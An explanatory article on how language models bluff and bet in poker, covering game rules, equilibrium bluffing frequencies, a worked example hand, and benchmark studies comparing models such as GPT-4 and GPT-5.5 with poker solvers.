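# Bluffing and betting by language models in poker

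## Poker, bluffing and how a language model plays

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on who holds the best hand while keeping some or all of their cards hidden. The bets go into a pot, which a player can win by showing the best cards at the end or by betting until everyone else gives up. The second way of winning makes bluffing possible. Game theorists have studied simplified poker since the mid-twentieth century because it combines chance and hidden information but is small enough to analyze mathematically. Since at least 2023, researchers have also had large language models, the text-producing programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, play poker.

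### How the betting works

A hand of poker is one complete deal, though the word also means a player's cards. Each hand starts with forced bets, so that there is something to win. In some games, every player pays the same small amount, called an ante. In others, only two players pay, one posting the small blind and the other the big blind, which is usually twice as much.

The players then act in turn. If there is no bet to match, a player may bet or check (pass the turn without betting). Once there is a bet, the next player must fold (give up the cards and any chips already in the pot), call (match the bet) or raise (match it and add more). The round ends when everyone still in the hand has put in the same amount. If at least two players remain after the last round, they turn over their cards in the showdown, and the best hand takes the pot.

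A player who wins because everyone else folded doesn't have to show their cards, so someone who folds to a bluff usually doesn't learn that it was one. In *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper on modelling poker opponents that first appeared in 2005, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) count these folded hands among the main obstacles to learning how somebody plays, because each fold leaves only a partial record.

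The order in which players act, called position, also matters. The player who acts later in a betting round is "in position" and has the advantage of having seen whether the other checked or bet. In two-player Texas Hold'em, the dealer posts the small blind and acts first in the opening round, then last in every later round. The deal passes to the other player after each hand, so the advantage evens out over a match.

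### Three games

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Both players ante one chip and take one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player checks or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second player folds or calls. If the first player checks, the second player can either check, which leads to a showdown, or bet one chip, after which the first player folds or calls. There are no raises. Each player has two decision points and three possible cards, so the game has twelve situations in which a player must make a decision.

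The game is small enough to solve by hand, but it still contains a real bluff. The jack loses every showdown, so a bet with it can gain only by making a queen fold. Researchers can therefore count every bet with a jack as a bluff, without making a judgement call, and compare how often a player bluffs with the mathematically correct frequencies.

Leduc Hold'em is a slightly larger game, which Southey and colleagues built to keep the strategic elements of the full game at a size that computers could handle. The deck has six cards, two suits of three ranks. Both players ante one chip, receive a private card and bet in units of two chips. The dealer then turns up one public card, and the players bet again in units of four. Each round allows at most two bets, counting a raise as one. According to *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2021),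 a private card that matches the public card wins the showdown. If neither matches, the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot. A player can lose at most 13 chips in one hand: one for the ante, four in the first round and eight in the second.

Leduc adds a public card. A king that was ahead in the first round can lose to a jack in the second, so players must revise their guesses about each other halfway through, and a hand bluffed in the first round may become the best one. Computers can still work out equilibrium strategies for the game.

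Studies of "Leduc" poker do not all use the same rules. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Zaciragic, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) used a full deck of 52 cards, blinds of one and two chips instead of antes, and suits to break ties. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran language models in RLCard, an open software package. Its version of the game also had blinds of one and two chips, and a player could lose 14 chips in a single hand. Readers therefore need to check the rules before comparing bluffing rates from different "Leduc" studies.

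Texas Hold'em is the form of poker people usually play. Each player gets two private cards from a full deck, and a "preflop" betting round follows. The dealer then turns up three public cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a "postflop" betting round after each stage. At showdown, a player's hand is the best five cards from their two private cards and the five public ones.

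In limit Hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet. Southey and colleagues used 10 units in the first two rounds and 20 in the last two, with at most four bets a round. In no-limit Hold'em a player may bet anything from a set minimum up to all their chips. Brown and Sandholm (2017) put the two-player limit game at about 10¹³ decision points and the no-limit game at 10¹⁶¹. Researchers have solved the limit game almost exactly, but no computer can go through the no-limit game even once, so solvers (programs that compute approximate equilibrium strategies) have to simplify it or work on the part being played.

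Limit Hold'em lets experimenters use a realistic game without having to deal with varying bet sizes. No-limit Hold'em is the game that most poker writing is about today, and the only one of these games in which the price of a call varies freely. In Kuhn poker a caller always pays one chip to win three, so the game is a poor test of whether a model notices the price.

Many of the experiments use two-player poker, called "heads-up". Brown and Sandholm's reason is that with more players, two of them can collude, or one bad player can make a mediocre one look good.

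### One hand, played through

Suppose Ruth and Carl play no-limit Hold'em with blinds of 50 and 100. Ruth is the dealer and pays the small blind. She holds 7♠ 6♠ and raises to 250, and Carl calls with A♣ 9♣. The pot is 500.

The flop is K♠ 9♦ 4♠. Carl now has a pair of nines. Ruth has nothing yet, but she has four spades, and a fifth would give her a flush, which beats any pair. Carl checks, Ruth bets 250 and Carl calls, so the pot is 1,000. The turn is 2♥ and both check.

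With one card to come, 44 cards are neither on the table nor in the two hands. Ruth wins if the last card is one of the nine remaining spades and loses otherwise. Her equity, the share of the pot she would collect on average with no more betting, is 9/44, or about 20%, which is worth roughly 205 chips.

The river is J♦. Ruth has missed her draw, and her hand will lose to almost anything Carl could have called with. Carl checks again, and Ruth bets 500. This is a bluff, which is a bet or raise with a hand unlikely to win if called, made so that better hands fold. If she had held K♥ Q♥, the same bet would have been a value bet, which is made with a strong hand in the hope that worse hands call.

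Carl sees the same bet either way. He can think about Ruth's range, meaning all the hands she could hold given the betting so far, each with its probability. That range includes kings, a queen and ten that the jack has just turned into a straight, and spades that missed their flush. His nines beat little in that range except bluffs.

Carl must pay 500 to win the 1,500 already in the middle. These are his pot odds, and they mean a call breaks even if he wins 500/2,000, or 25%, of the time. If Ruth had bet 1,000 instead, he would be paying 1,000 to win 2,000 and would need to win a third of the time. Facing the 500 bet, Carl has to judge whether bluffs make up more than a quarter of the hands Ruth would bet this way. Game theory gives a figure for what that proportion should be.

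Ruth has not said anything false. She put chips in the pot, which the rules allow with any two cards, and left Carl to draw his own conclusions. Because a bluff is a bet and not a statement, a language model can bluff without writing anything untrue. It could even tell the researchers truthfully that it has missed its flush and wants a better hand to fold, as long as its opponent sees only the bet. How often a model bluffs is therefore poor evidence of whether it is honest in conversation.

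### The model at the table

A language model takes in text, so it needs a written description of the poker game. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) prints the full prompt from its matches between language models and a near-equilibrium program. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert player, that its opponent is a solver trying to approximate a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own), and that its sole objective is to maximise its expected winnings. It then lists the betting round, the public cards, the pot, the chip stacks, the model's seat and private cards, the legal actions, the smallest and largest permitted raise, and the betting so far in a compact code.

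In that code, Ruth's last decision would arrive with the cards `7s6s`, the board `Ks9d4s2hJd` and this history:

`b250 c _ k b250 c _ k k _ k`

Here `b` marks a bet or raise to the given total, `c` a call and `k` a check, and an underscore marks the end of a betting round. The model must reply with one or two sentences of reasoning, a letter for its action and, if it bets or raises, an amount. Ruth's bluff would be the letter `b` and the number 500. Ordinary software reads the letter and the amount and moves the chips.

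Dai and colleagues use a template that turns the game into a description in everyday language. They write the model's choice at turn *t* as a draw from a probability distribution, μ(· | f(h_t)), where h_t is everything the player has seen and done so far and f is the template. The model therefore receives only the template's description of the game.

A language model can misread its own cards. Provost and colleagues found that all the language models they tested occasionally mistook two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, held K♥ J♠ and described it as a strong suited hand. Such mistakes make bluffs harder to count, because someone who looks only at the cards and chips may record a bluff when the model was betting for value on a hand it had misread.

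A model carries no information from one hand to the next unless the prompt includes it. The prompt used by Provost and colleagues covers only the current hand, and both players start every hand with 20,000 chips. A model in that match can respond to pot odds and position, but it cannot detect that its opponent folds too much. To test whether a model can detect this, an experimenter has to include the earlier hands, or notes on them, in the prompt.

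Models also differ in how much reasoning they do before answering. A reasoning model first generates a long chain of reasoning, and its maker often offers several levels of effort. Provost and colleagues report totals for 5,000 hands that work out to about a minute and a half per hand for GPT-5.3 at its "High" setting and more than five minutes at "Extra High". GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model with reasoning switched off, took about three seconds per hand. Even with reasoning off, the required format puts the short explanation before the action, so a model that follows that order writes some sort of reason before it commits any chips.

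None of these models had a calculator, worked examples or a strategy guide. They received only the state of the game and a general instruction. This default prompt is the fairest way to observe a model's own habits.

### Keeping score

Players measure results in big blinds, which makes games at different stakes comparable. The usual unit is bb/100, the number of big blinds won per 100 hands. Researchers often prefer mbb/hand, thousandths of a big blind won per hand, and 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand. A player who folds every hand heads-up alternately loses half a big blind and a whole one, which averages 75 bb/100, minus what the player wins when the opponent folds first. Provost and colleagues measured a loss of 64.6 bb/100 for a program that did this, and they put a strong professional's winnings at around 5 bb/100.

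Top poker professionals commonly lose money over as many as 10,000 hands through bad cards alone, according to Facebook's (2019) account of a poker program called Pluribus. A few hundred hands between two language models are therefore very weak evidence of which plays better, unless the experimenter takes steps to remove the effect of luck.

Specialised programs passed the best human players years ago. In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's Libratus beat four top professionals at heads-up no-limit Hold'em by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, over 120,000 hands. In 2019, Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player tables by about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Both programs computed their strategies by playing simulated games against themselves, without imitating human games or writing.

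### Strategy or story

Before any special training, language models learn about poker largely from text. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) argue that this text is poorly suited to teaching equilibrium play. Forum posts and coaching examples mostly explain memorable hands, or plays that exploited a particular opponent. They rarely set out how to play a whole range. In a pilot experiment, the researchers trained an open Qwen model on posts from the poker forum Two Plus Two. The model learned the vocabulary and some rules of thumb but did not reliably learn the logic of ranges.

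The gap matters more for bluffing than for most of poker. As Brown and Sandholm point out, the value of an action in a game like poker depends on how often the player takes it, which an account of one hand leaves out.

Ruth's river bet is the kind of hand poker writers like to describe, in which a flush draw misses, the opponent keeps checking, and a bet might win the pot. A model that bets 500 there may have weighed the price and Carl's likely range, or it may be continuing a familiar story. A single bet can't distinguish the two, because good poker books recommend many sound bluffs. Researchers can test whether a model's bluffs follow the strategic situation or the habits of poker writing by keeping the cards the same and changing the bet size, the order of acting, or Carl's play, for example by having him never fold.

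## How often a sound player bluffs, and what should change it

When Ruth bet 500 into a pot of 1,000, Carl needed to win a quarter of the time to break even on a call. Ruth should therefore aim to bluff with a quarter of the hands she bets this way. If she bluffs less often, Carl can fold his pair of nines every time, and her strong hands never win more than the 1,000 already in the pot. If she bluffs more often, he can call every time and profit on average. At exactly a quarter, he does equally well whether he calls or folds.

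### The last bet

The reasoning works for a bet of any size *b*, where the pot is 1 and a half-pot bet is *b* = ½. There are no more cards to come, and the bettor holds either a certain winner or a certain loser. The opponent knows how likely each is, but not which one the bettor holds. Ferguson and Ferguson call this situation Basic Endgame in *The Endgame in Poker*.

The caller risks *b* to win 1 + *b*, the pot plus the bet. If a share *s* of the bets are bluffs, a call breaks even when *s*(1 + *b*) = (1 − *s*)*b*, which gives

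*s* = *b* / (1 + 2*b*).

The bluffer risks *b* to win 1. If the opponent folds a share *f* of the time, a bluff breaks even when *f* = (1 − *f*)*b*, which gives

*f* = *b* / (1 + *b*).

The opponent therefore has to continue the other 1/(1 + *b*) of the time. If the opponent continues less often, the bettor can profit by betting any two cards.

| Size of bet | Bluffs as a share of bets | Folds needed for a bluff to break even | How often the opponent must continue |
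|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the pot | 17% | 20% | 80% |
| Half the pot | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| The pot | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 67% | 33% |

The share of bluffs can rise with bet size because larger bets give the caller worse pot odds, but it never reaches one half. Zolotow (2019), in *Thoughts on Game Theory*, a magazine column for poker players, gives the same percentages and warns that such clean situations are fairly rare. In real hands, a called bluff sometimes wins and a value bet sometimes loses.

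The second column gives bluffs as a share of all bets. The chance that a player should bet a weak hand also depends on how often the player has a strong one. Friedman's *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971) has an example in which a player appears to have the winning hand a quarter of the time and can bet the pot. That player should bluff with one weak hand in six. Out of 120 hands, 30 are strong and 90 are weak, and betting all 30 along with 15 of the 90 makes 45 bets, a third of them bluffs. If 60 of the 120 hands were strong, the player should bluff with half of the other 60, a rate that would be far too high in the first case. Once strong hands make up two-thirds of the total, a player making pot-sized bets should bet everything, and the opponent should always fold.

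At these frequencies the bluffs earn nothing on average. The profit comes from the strong hands, because the opponent has to call some of the time. If Friedman's player never bet, they would win the pot 25% of the time. With the right mix of pot-sized bets, their average winnings rise to 37.5% of the pot.

All this applies to the last round of betting. Ferguson and Ferguson also solve a version with several rounds, in which the cards dealt between rounds don't change who is ahead. In their example, the pot starts at $20 and the player can make one pot-sized bet in each of three rounds, of $20, $60 and $180. If he has the winning hand a quarter of the time, he should bet 19/24 of his losing hands in the first round. He should bet again with 10/19 of those in the second round, and with 2/5 of the remaining ones in the third. Bluffs then make up about 70% of his bets in the first round, 56%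 in the second and 33% in the third. A bluffing rate that would be much too high on the river can therefore be correct on the flop, so a model's average over all rounds is of little use by itself.

### The exact answer for Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker the pot is two chips and the bet is one, so every bet is half the pot. Kuhn worked out all the equilibrium strategies in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. The table gives the probability of betting, or of calling when facing a bet, in the notation of *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026).

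| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, opening | α | 0 | 3α |
| First player, facing a bet after checking | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
| Second player, after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player, facing a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first player has an equilibrium strategy for every α from 0 to 1/3, while the second player has only one.

For a half-pot bet, the formula gives one bluff in every four bets, and both players bluff at that rate. The first player bets jacks and kings in the ratio α to 3α, so a quarter of those bets are bluffs whenever α is above zero. After a check, the second player bets every king and a third of the jacks, so a quarter of those bets are bluffs too.

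The folding frequencies fit as well. A half-pot bluff should succeed a third of the time. When the first player bets a jack, the opponent has a king half the time and always calls, and has a queen half the time and folds it two times out of three. The bluff therefore succeeds ½ × ⅔ of the time, or one third. When the second player bluffs, the first player calls with a queen with probability 1/3 + α, which keeps the success rate at a third. The more kings the first player bets at the start, the fewer remain among the hands that checked, so the first player has to call more often with queens.

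Because α can take a range of values, a first player who never bluffs with the jack may be playing perfectly, as long as they never bet the king either. Anyone testing a model in the first seat therefore has to look at its jack and king bets together. The second seat is easier to judge, because the only correct frequency for betting the jack after a check is one time in three.

At equilibrium the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributed this to being forced to take the initiative. The case α = 0, in which the first player always checks, shows where the loss comes from. If the second player always checked too, wins and losses over the six possible deals would cancel out. But the second player bets every king and some jacks. Compared with both players always checking, a first player with a queen loses an average of a third of a chip more against a king and wins a third of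 a chip less against a jack. A first player with a king gains a third of a chip by calling the jack's bluffs. The net loss is a third of a chip over six equally likely deals, or 1/18 per hand.

Acting first is a disadvantage when the other player can bet after a check. In a model by the mathematician John von Neumann, the second player can't bet after a check, and the first player has the advantage. In *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, Ferguson and Ferguson put that advantage at 1/9 of an ante per hand with pot-sized bets.

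Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. When it equals the pot, there is an equilibrium in which nobody bluffs. A pot-sized bluff has to work half the time to break even, but a player bluffing with a jack will face a king half the time, and no one folds a king. The bluff therefore breaks even at best, and only against a player who always folds a queen. Whether a larger bet justifies more bluffs also depends on how often the opponent has a hand too good to fold.

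### Why a sound player mixes

Suppose Ruth never bluffs. Carl should then fold whenever she bets, but if he does, she should start bluffing with everything. He should respond by always calling, and then she should stop bluffing again. The cycle ends only when both players use mixed strategies, choosing between actions at random with set probabilities.

If an equilibrium strategy mixes actions with a hand, those actions must be worth the same. Wang and colleagues explain that if betting a hand earned more than checking it, the player could gain by betting it more often, so the strategy would not be an equilibrium. Any action the player never takes with that hand must be worth no more than the ones in the mix. In a solver's output, the values are only approximately equal because the solution is approximate.

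As a result, Ruth can't find the right bluffing frequency by watching her own results. If Carl calls half-pot bets at the equilibrium rate, she does equally well however often she bluffs. The reason to bluff a quarter of the time is that Carl then can't profit by changing his play.

Galfond's *A Pile of Non-Mistakes* (2026) describes how this misleads people who practise against a solver. A player learns that a frightening river bluff is worth about zero, so they skip it and all the similar ones. No single decision loses them money, but a human opponent may notice that they nearly always have a strong hand when they bet big, and stop calling.

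The same problem affects tests of language models. A model that skips every break-even bluff loses nothing against a fixed equilibrium strategy, so a match against a program playing that strategy, or a score based on the value lost at each decision, could miss the fault completely. Researchers have to count bluffs over many hands or use an opponent that adapts to find it.

They can also calculate exploitability, which is the most an opponent who knows a fixed strategy could win against it on average. If Friedman's player makes pot-sized bets and has the winning hand a quarter of the time, sound play is worth an average of 37.5% of the pot. If the player never bluffs, an opponent who knows this folds to every bet, and the average drops to 25%. If the player bluffs with every weak hand, the opponent always calls, and the player loses an average of 25% of the pot. Compared with sound play, bluffing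 with every weak hand costs this player five times as much as never bluffing. According to Murgoci and colleagues, exploitability can be calculated exactly for Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em.

### When the opponent makes mistakes

An equilibrium strategy protects a player against every opponent, but it doesn't win as much as possible from a weak one. If Carl folds to half-pot bets more than a third of the time, Ruth should bluff with all her weak hands. If he never folds, she should stop bluffing and bet for value with slightly weaker hands than before.

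The best response switches from never bluffing to always bluffing when the opponent's folding rate passes the break-even point. In Zolotow's example, an opponent folds to quarter-pot bets 40% of the time, twice the break-even rate. Each bluff then earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25, or a quarter of the pot. The writer and poker player Nate Silver says in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025) that nearly every hand is a mix of actions at equilibrium, but any read on the opponent moves a player from indifference towards one best action.

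Two of the artificial opponents that Murgoci and colleagues wrote for Kuhn poker show how much the best bluffing rate can depend on the opponent. Their "nit" bets or calls with a king and otherwise checks or folds. Their "calling station" also opens with a bet when it has a king, but calls any bet with a queen. If the second player has a jack and either opponent checks, that opponent must have a queen. A bet then wins the pot every time against the nit, but against the calling station the second player loses two chips instead of the one it would lose by checking. The equilibrium strategy is to bet a jack one time in three against both, but the best strategy is to bet every jack against the nit and none against the calling station.

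Murgoci and colleagues trained a neural network (not a language model) to use a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. Playing Leduc Hold'em against a group of flawed opponents, it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand with the record and 0.54 when the researchers hid it. But none of these opponents adapted to its play.

Exploiting an opponent's habit is risky because real opponents can adapt. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who always plays scissors against an opponent who always plays paper will win until the opponent switches to rock. In the same way, if Ruth bluffs with every weak hand because Carl has been folding, she will lose heavily once he starts calling.

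She may also be wrong about Carl. An opponent who folds exactly half the time will still fold at least 15 times out of 25 in about one run in five. A player who takes that as proof that the opponent folds too much will abandon a sound strategy for no reason. Some poker teachers therefore recommend starting close to equilibrium and departing from it only after watching the opponent for a while.

### Cards instead of coins

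Discussing Pluribus in Smithsonian Magazine, the professional Darren Elias said most people can't mix their play in a perfectly random and consistent way. To randomize his play, Silver sometimes uses the tournament clock, bluffing if it shows a high number and playing more passively if it shows a low one.

In Hold'em a player can often do without such tricks, because the private cards are already random and the opponent can't see them. The player only needs to decide in advance which weak hands to bluff with.

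In the models in Ferguson and Ferguson's second paper, each player receives a random number between 0 and 1 instead of cards, and the higher number wins. In the mathematician Émile Borel's version, the first player has to bet or fold. The player can always bluff with certain weak hands or toss a weighted coin for each weak hand, and both methods are optimal as long as the player bluffs with the right proportion of weak hands overall.

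In von Neumann's version, a player who doesn't bet can still win the showdown, so it's best to bluff with the very worst hands and check the better weak hands, which may win without a bet. With pot-sized bets, the first player bets any number above 7/9 or below 1/9 and checks everything in between. Strong hands then account for 2/9 of all deals and bluffs for 1/9, so a third of the bets are bluffs, as the formula requires. The player's number fully determines whether they bet, but an opponent who knows the rule still can't tell a bluff from a strong hand.

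With real cards, the choice of bluffs also depends on blockers, which are cards in a player's own hand that make certain hands less likely for the opponent. In a later column, Zolotow imagines reaching the river with 100 possible hands, 40 of them worth a value bet. With a pot-sized bet, 20 of the other 60 should be bluffs. He recommends bluffing with hands that can't win a showdown and don't contain cards from the draws the opponent may have missed. Those missed draws are the hands most likely to fold, so the bluffer wants the opponent to have them.

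This makes Ruth's bluff with 7♠ 6♠ look less obvious. Her hand has almost no chance of winning at showdown, which is a reason to bet it. But because she holds two spades, Carl is less likely to have missed a spade flush and more likely to have a pair. By Zolotow's reasoning, an equally weak hand without spades would be a better bluff. Working out how much better would take a solver.

The caller can use private cards in the same way. Ferguson and Ferguson give an example from five-card stud, in which most of the cards lie face up. One player shows 5, 6, 7 and 8 and needs a 4 or 9 as his hidden card to make a straight. If he bets the pot, his opponent should always call when her hidden card is a 4 or 9, because holding a card he needs makes his straight less likely. With any other card she should fold 43 times in 70. Against a bluff she folds half the time overall, as in the simpler game, but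 she now calls less often when he has the straight.

Kuhn poker has only one jack, so a second player who wants to bet it a third of the time needs a source of randomness other than the cards. A language model could fail there because it misunderstands bluffing, or because it can't act at random with the right probability. In Hold'em, a model that always plays a given hand the same way can still bluff about as often as it should. But it will differ from the solver on many individual hands, because the solver mixes its actions with most of them.

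### Telling strategy from imitation

Wang and colleagues also point out that human poker data mostly shows pure strategies, in which one action is the right play, while an equilibrium often requires a mix of actions. A model that learned to bluff by imitating this data should react differently from a strategic player when one feature of a hand changes.

| What changes | A strategic bluffer | An imitator of poker writing |
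|---|---|---|
| Bet size | Includes more bluffs among large river bets than small ones, and folds more often to large bets | Bluffs where a bluff makes a good story, with little regard to the price |
| Position | Adjusts the number of bluffs to the strong hands it would bet from that seat, and to what the opponent's check reveals | Bluffs more when acting last, and avoids plays with a bad reputation |
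| Opponent | Bluffs with every weak hand against someone who folds too much, and never against someone who never folds | Adjusts when the prompt calls the opponent a "calling station", but perhaps not when only the record of past hands shows it |
| Wording | Plays the same way if the cards, bets and other information are the same | Bluffs more when the description resembles a familiar bluff |

Many possible tests can't distinguish understanding from repeating common advice, because that advice is often right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Basic Strategy*, a set of slides from a poker course, teaches that more hands are playable from later positions. A model that bluffs more in late position may understand why or may just be repeating the advice. The same is true of a model that stops bluffing when the prompt says its opponent never folds, since Zolotow gives players similar advice.

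Cases where common advice and a solver disagree can help show whether a model is imitating that advice. One example is the "donk bet", in which a player who only called in the previous round opens the betting in the next one. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that professionals usually consider it a mistake, but that Pluribus did it much more often than they do. A model that imitates common advice would probably avoid the donk bet, even in hands where a solver uses it regularly.

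Bet size should also change how often a player bluffs. Zolotow says he often hears commentators recommend a small bet for a player with a wide range of hands. Against good opponents, he writes, this is the opposite of what game theory recommends, because small bets should be mostly for value. A model could have memorised the correct percentages from his column, so an experimenter would do better to use a size that published charts leave out. A river bet of 0.37 times the pot, for example, should be a bluff about 21% of the time. A model whose bluffs kept to the formula at unusual sizes would be responding to the bet size, even if it had learned the formula from poker writing.

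## Single decisions compared with a solver's answer

The quickest way to compare a language model with a solver is to test single decisions. A researcher describes one situation, such as Carl's when he holds a pair of nines and needs 500 to call, asks the model for its action, and looks up what the solver does with the same cards and betting. Nobody plays the hand out, so the luck of the deal can't affect the score, and every model can face identical questions. Matches take much longer. In *POKERBENCH*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three versions of one model play each other, and needed 50,000 hands per pair for a ranking they trusted.

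### Opening hands in 2023

The earliest study of this kind looked only at the first decision of a hand. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 Good Poker Players?*, Gupta (2023) described to each model a nine-player no-limit table where everyone before it had folded. The model could fold, raise or "limp", which means calling the big blind without raising. Before the flop, suits matter only in whether the two cards share one, so the 1,326 possible pairs of cards reduce to 169 types. Gupta asked about all 169 in each of the eight seats where the decision can arise, for a total of 1,352 questions. ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) answered each question ten times and GPT-4 five times. Gupta kept the most common answer and compared it with published equilibrium charts.

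Under the charts, a player folds about 90% of hands in the first seat but only about half in the dealer's seat, called the button. The player limps only from the small blind.

Both models played more hands from later seats, as they should. ChatGPT always raised with a pair of aces and always folded a seven and a two of different suits, the worst starting hand. But it raised too few hands, especially on the button, and limped with some that it should have raised or folded. When Gupta explicitly asked for game theory optimal play, it limped much less and raised more, though still not often enough.

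GPT-4 had the opposite fault and raised too often from the middle of the table onward, though it stayed close to the charts in the early seats and never limped. When asked for game theory optimal play, it raised even more often, including 90% of hands on the button, compared with about half in the charts.

This is a fair test of position, because the cards stayed the same and only the seat changed. It also has some bearing on bluffing, since a raise on the button with a poor hand makes much of its profit when both blinds fold. GPT-4 made more of these raises in later seats, but it made too many, as if it had learned the usual advice about late position without the numbers behind it. Those numbers are easy to find, since Gupta points out that the internet is full of lessons and opening charts.

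Poker players write an ace and a four of the same suit as "A4s". Gupta also found that when the prompt put the lower card first, as in "4As", ChatGPT's choices became erratic, and it folded hands as strong as a suited ace-queen. Spelling the cards out disrupted its play less. The order of the cards makes no strategic difference, so at least part of ChatGPT's play depended on how closely the prompt resembled ordinary poker notation.

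Keeping only the most common answer makes bluffs harder to study, because a model that raised a hand six times out of ten looks the same on the chart as one that raised it every time.

More recent models still differ widely in how many hands they open. In two-player games, where the button should play far more hands than at a full table, *Game Arena* (2026) records opening rates from 52.8% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 98.3% for GPT-5 mini. Provost and colleagues found that the language models they charted mixed their actions much less than a near-equilibrium program did.

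### Eleven thousand situations with one right answer

Zhuang and colleagues built their PokerBench to cover the rest of the hand too. It has 11,000 situations from a six-player no-limit table, 1,000 of them preflop and 10,000 postflop. The preflop answers come from a commercial collection of solver strategies, and the researchers computed the postflop answers with an open-source solver.

The researchers simplified the game by allowing at most two raises before the flop and sorting flops into 11 types. K♥ 7♦ 2♠, for example, has one high card and makes straights and flushes unlikely, so players treat it much like A♥ 8♦ 3♠. The researchers drew equally from each type, then picked turn cards that led to different situations. If a flop had two cards of one suit, for instance, some of the turn cards added a third and some didn't.

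Two of their choices affect what the scores mean. They kept only hands where the solver takes one action more than half the time, so that every question has a single right answer. They also balanced the answers, with equal shares of folds, calls, checks, and bets or raises. Without this balancing, a program that folded every hand would score close to 90%.

"Action accuracy" is the share of questions on which a model picks the right kind of action. "Exact match" also requires the right amount for a bet or raise. The prompt included five solved examples and an instruction not to explain the answer. GPT-4 did best, with 53.55% on exact match and 65.54% on action accuracy. ChatGPT scored 29.96% and 39.69%. A player usually has two options when there is no bet to match and three when there is, so random guessing would get the action right between a third and a half of the time. ChatGPT may therefore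 have done no better than guessing. Zhuang and colleagues also trained smaller models on similar situations, and some of these scored higher than GPT-4 on the test.

The test is still hard for newer models. *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players* (Sattiraju) gave seven of them the same 11,000 questions without solved examples. GPT-5 mini chose the right action 59.9% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 59.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model than Haiku, scored only 49.1%, even with a reasoning budget. GPT-4 was given solved examples, so these figures don't show that it was better than the newer models.

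Sattiraju's main point is that one overall score doesn't show how a model fails. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, called almost indiscriminately, so it was the best of the seven models when the right action was a call and the worst on every other action.

A more basic problem is that a model can get full marks for never bluffing with a hand that the solver sometimes bluffs. If the solver bets a weak hand 30% of the time and checks it 70%, the right answer is "check". In Kuhn poker, a second player who always took the most likely equilibrium action would check every jack, fold every queen to a bet, and bet or call with every king. That player would score 100% on a test like PokerBench, but a first player who knew this strategy could bet every jack and fold a queen to every bet, and would then win a sixth of a chip per hand on average instead of losing an eighteenth.

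GPT-4 seems to have had a similar fault. Zhuang and colleagues also had it play 1,000 two-player hands against one of their trained models. When there was more than one raise before the flop, GPT-4 re-raised only with a pair of aces, a pair of kings or a suited ace-king. These make up 16 of the 1,326 possible starting hands, or 1.2%, and none is a bluff. An opponent who noticed could fold almost everything to a re-raise and lose very little. GPT-4's 66.5% action accuracy on the preflop questions doesn't reflect this, because a re-raise that the solver makes only occasionally with a weak hand never counts as the right answer.

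This is also hard to reconcile with Gupta's description of GPT-4, which raised 90% of hands on the button. In the match, Zhuang and colleagues judged that it made far too few opening raises. Both findings may be correct, since the prompts and the number of players differed, and opening is a different decision from re-raising. Still, they are a reason not to infer a model's general style from one set of fixed situations.

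### Asking for the whole mix

A better way to test bluffing is to have models give probabilities. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues gave eight configurations of recent models a public situation and a private hand, and had each predict how often a commercial solver would take each action. The hands came from a six-player game, on the flop or turn, with two players left. The solver's strategies lie within 0.3% of the pot of an exact equilibrium, by its usual measure. In the untreated condition, the models got no further help.

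The score is the action-averaged L1 distance. For each action *a*, take the difference between the solver's probability π\*(*a*) and the model's prediction π̂(*a*), ignore the sign, and average over the available actions:

L1 = (1/|A|) × Σ |π\*(*a*) − π̂(*a*)|

Here |A| is the number of actions. Wang and colleagues use three: check or call, fold, and bet or raise. Scores range from 0, for a perfect prediction, to 2/3, when the solver always takes one action and the model predicts that it always takes another.

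The number is easier to read after multiplying by 1.5, which gives the share of probability that the model put on the wrong actions.

| Model and reasoning setting | L1 distance to the solver | Probability on the wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, low | 0.158 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 0.185 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.186 | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.187 | 28% |
| Gemini-3.1 Flash | 0.211 | 32% |
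| Gemini-3.1 Pro, low | 0.235 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.254 | 38% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro, high | 0.268 | 40% |
| Average | 0.211 | 32% |

On average, the models' most likely action matched the solver's 57.2% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with GPT-4's higher result on PokerBench, because PokerBench left out hands where the solver's strategy has no clearly preferred action.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1 Pro both did slightly worse at the higher reasoning setting, but the test had only about 100 hands, so neither difference is very convincing. The hands also weren't a random sample of poker. Wang and colleagues wanted to test whether written rules drawn from the solver would help (they roughly halved the distance), so they chose hands that the solver plays differently from others in the same situation. An average over ordinary hands might be better or worse than 0.211.

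The model's probabilities were off even when it identified the solver's top action. In a set of 342 such predictions, the distance was 0.119, which means that about 18% of the probability was on the wrong actions.

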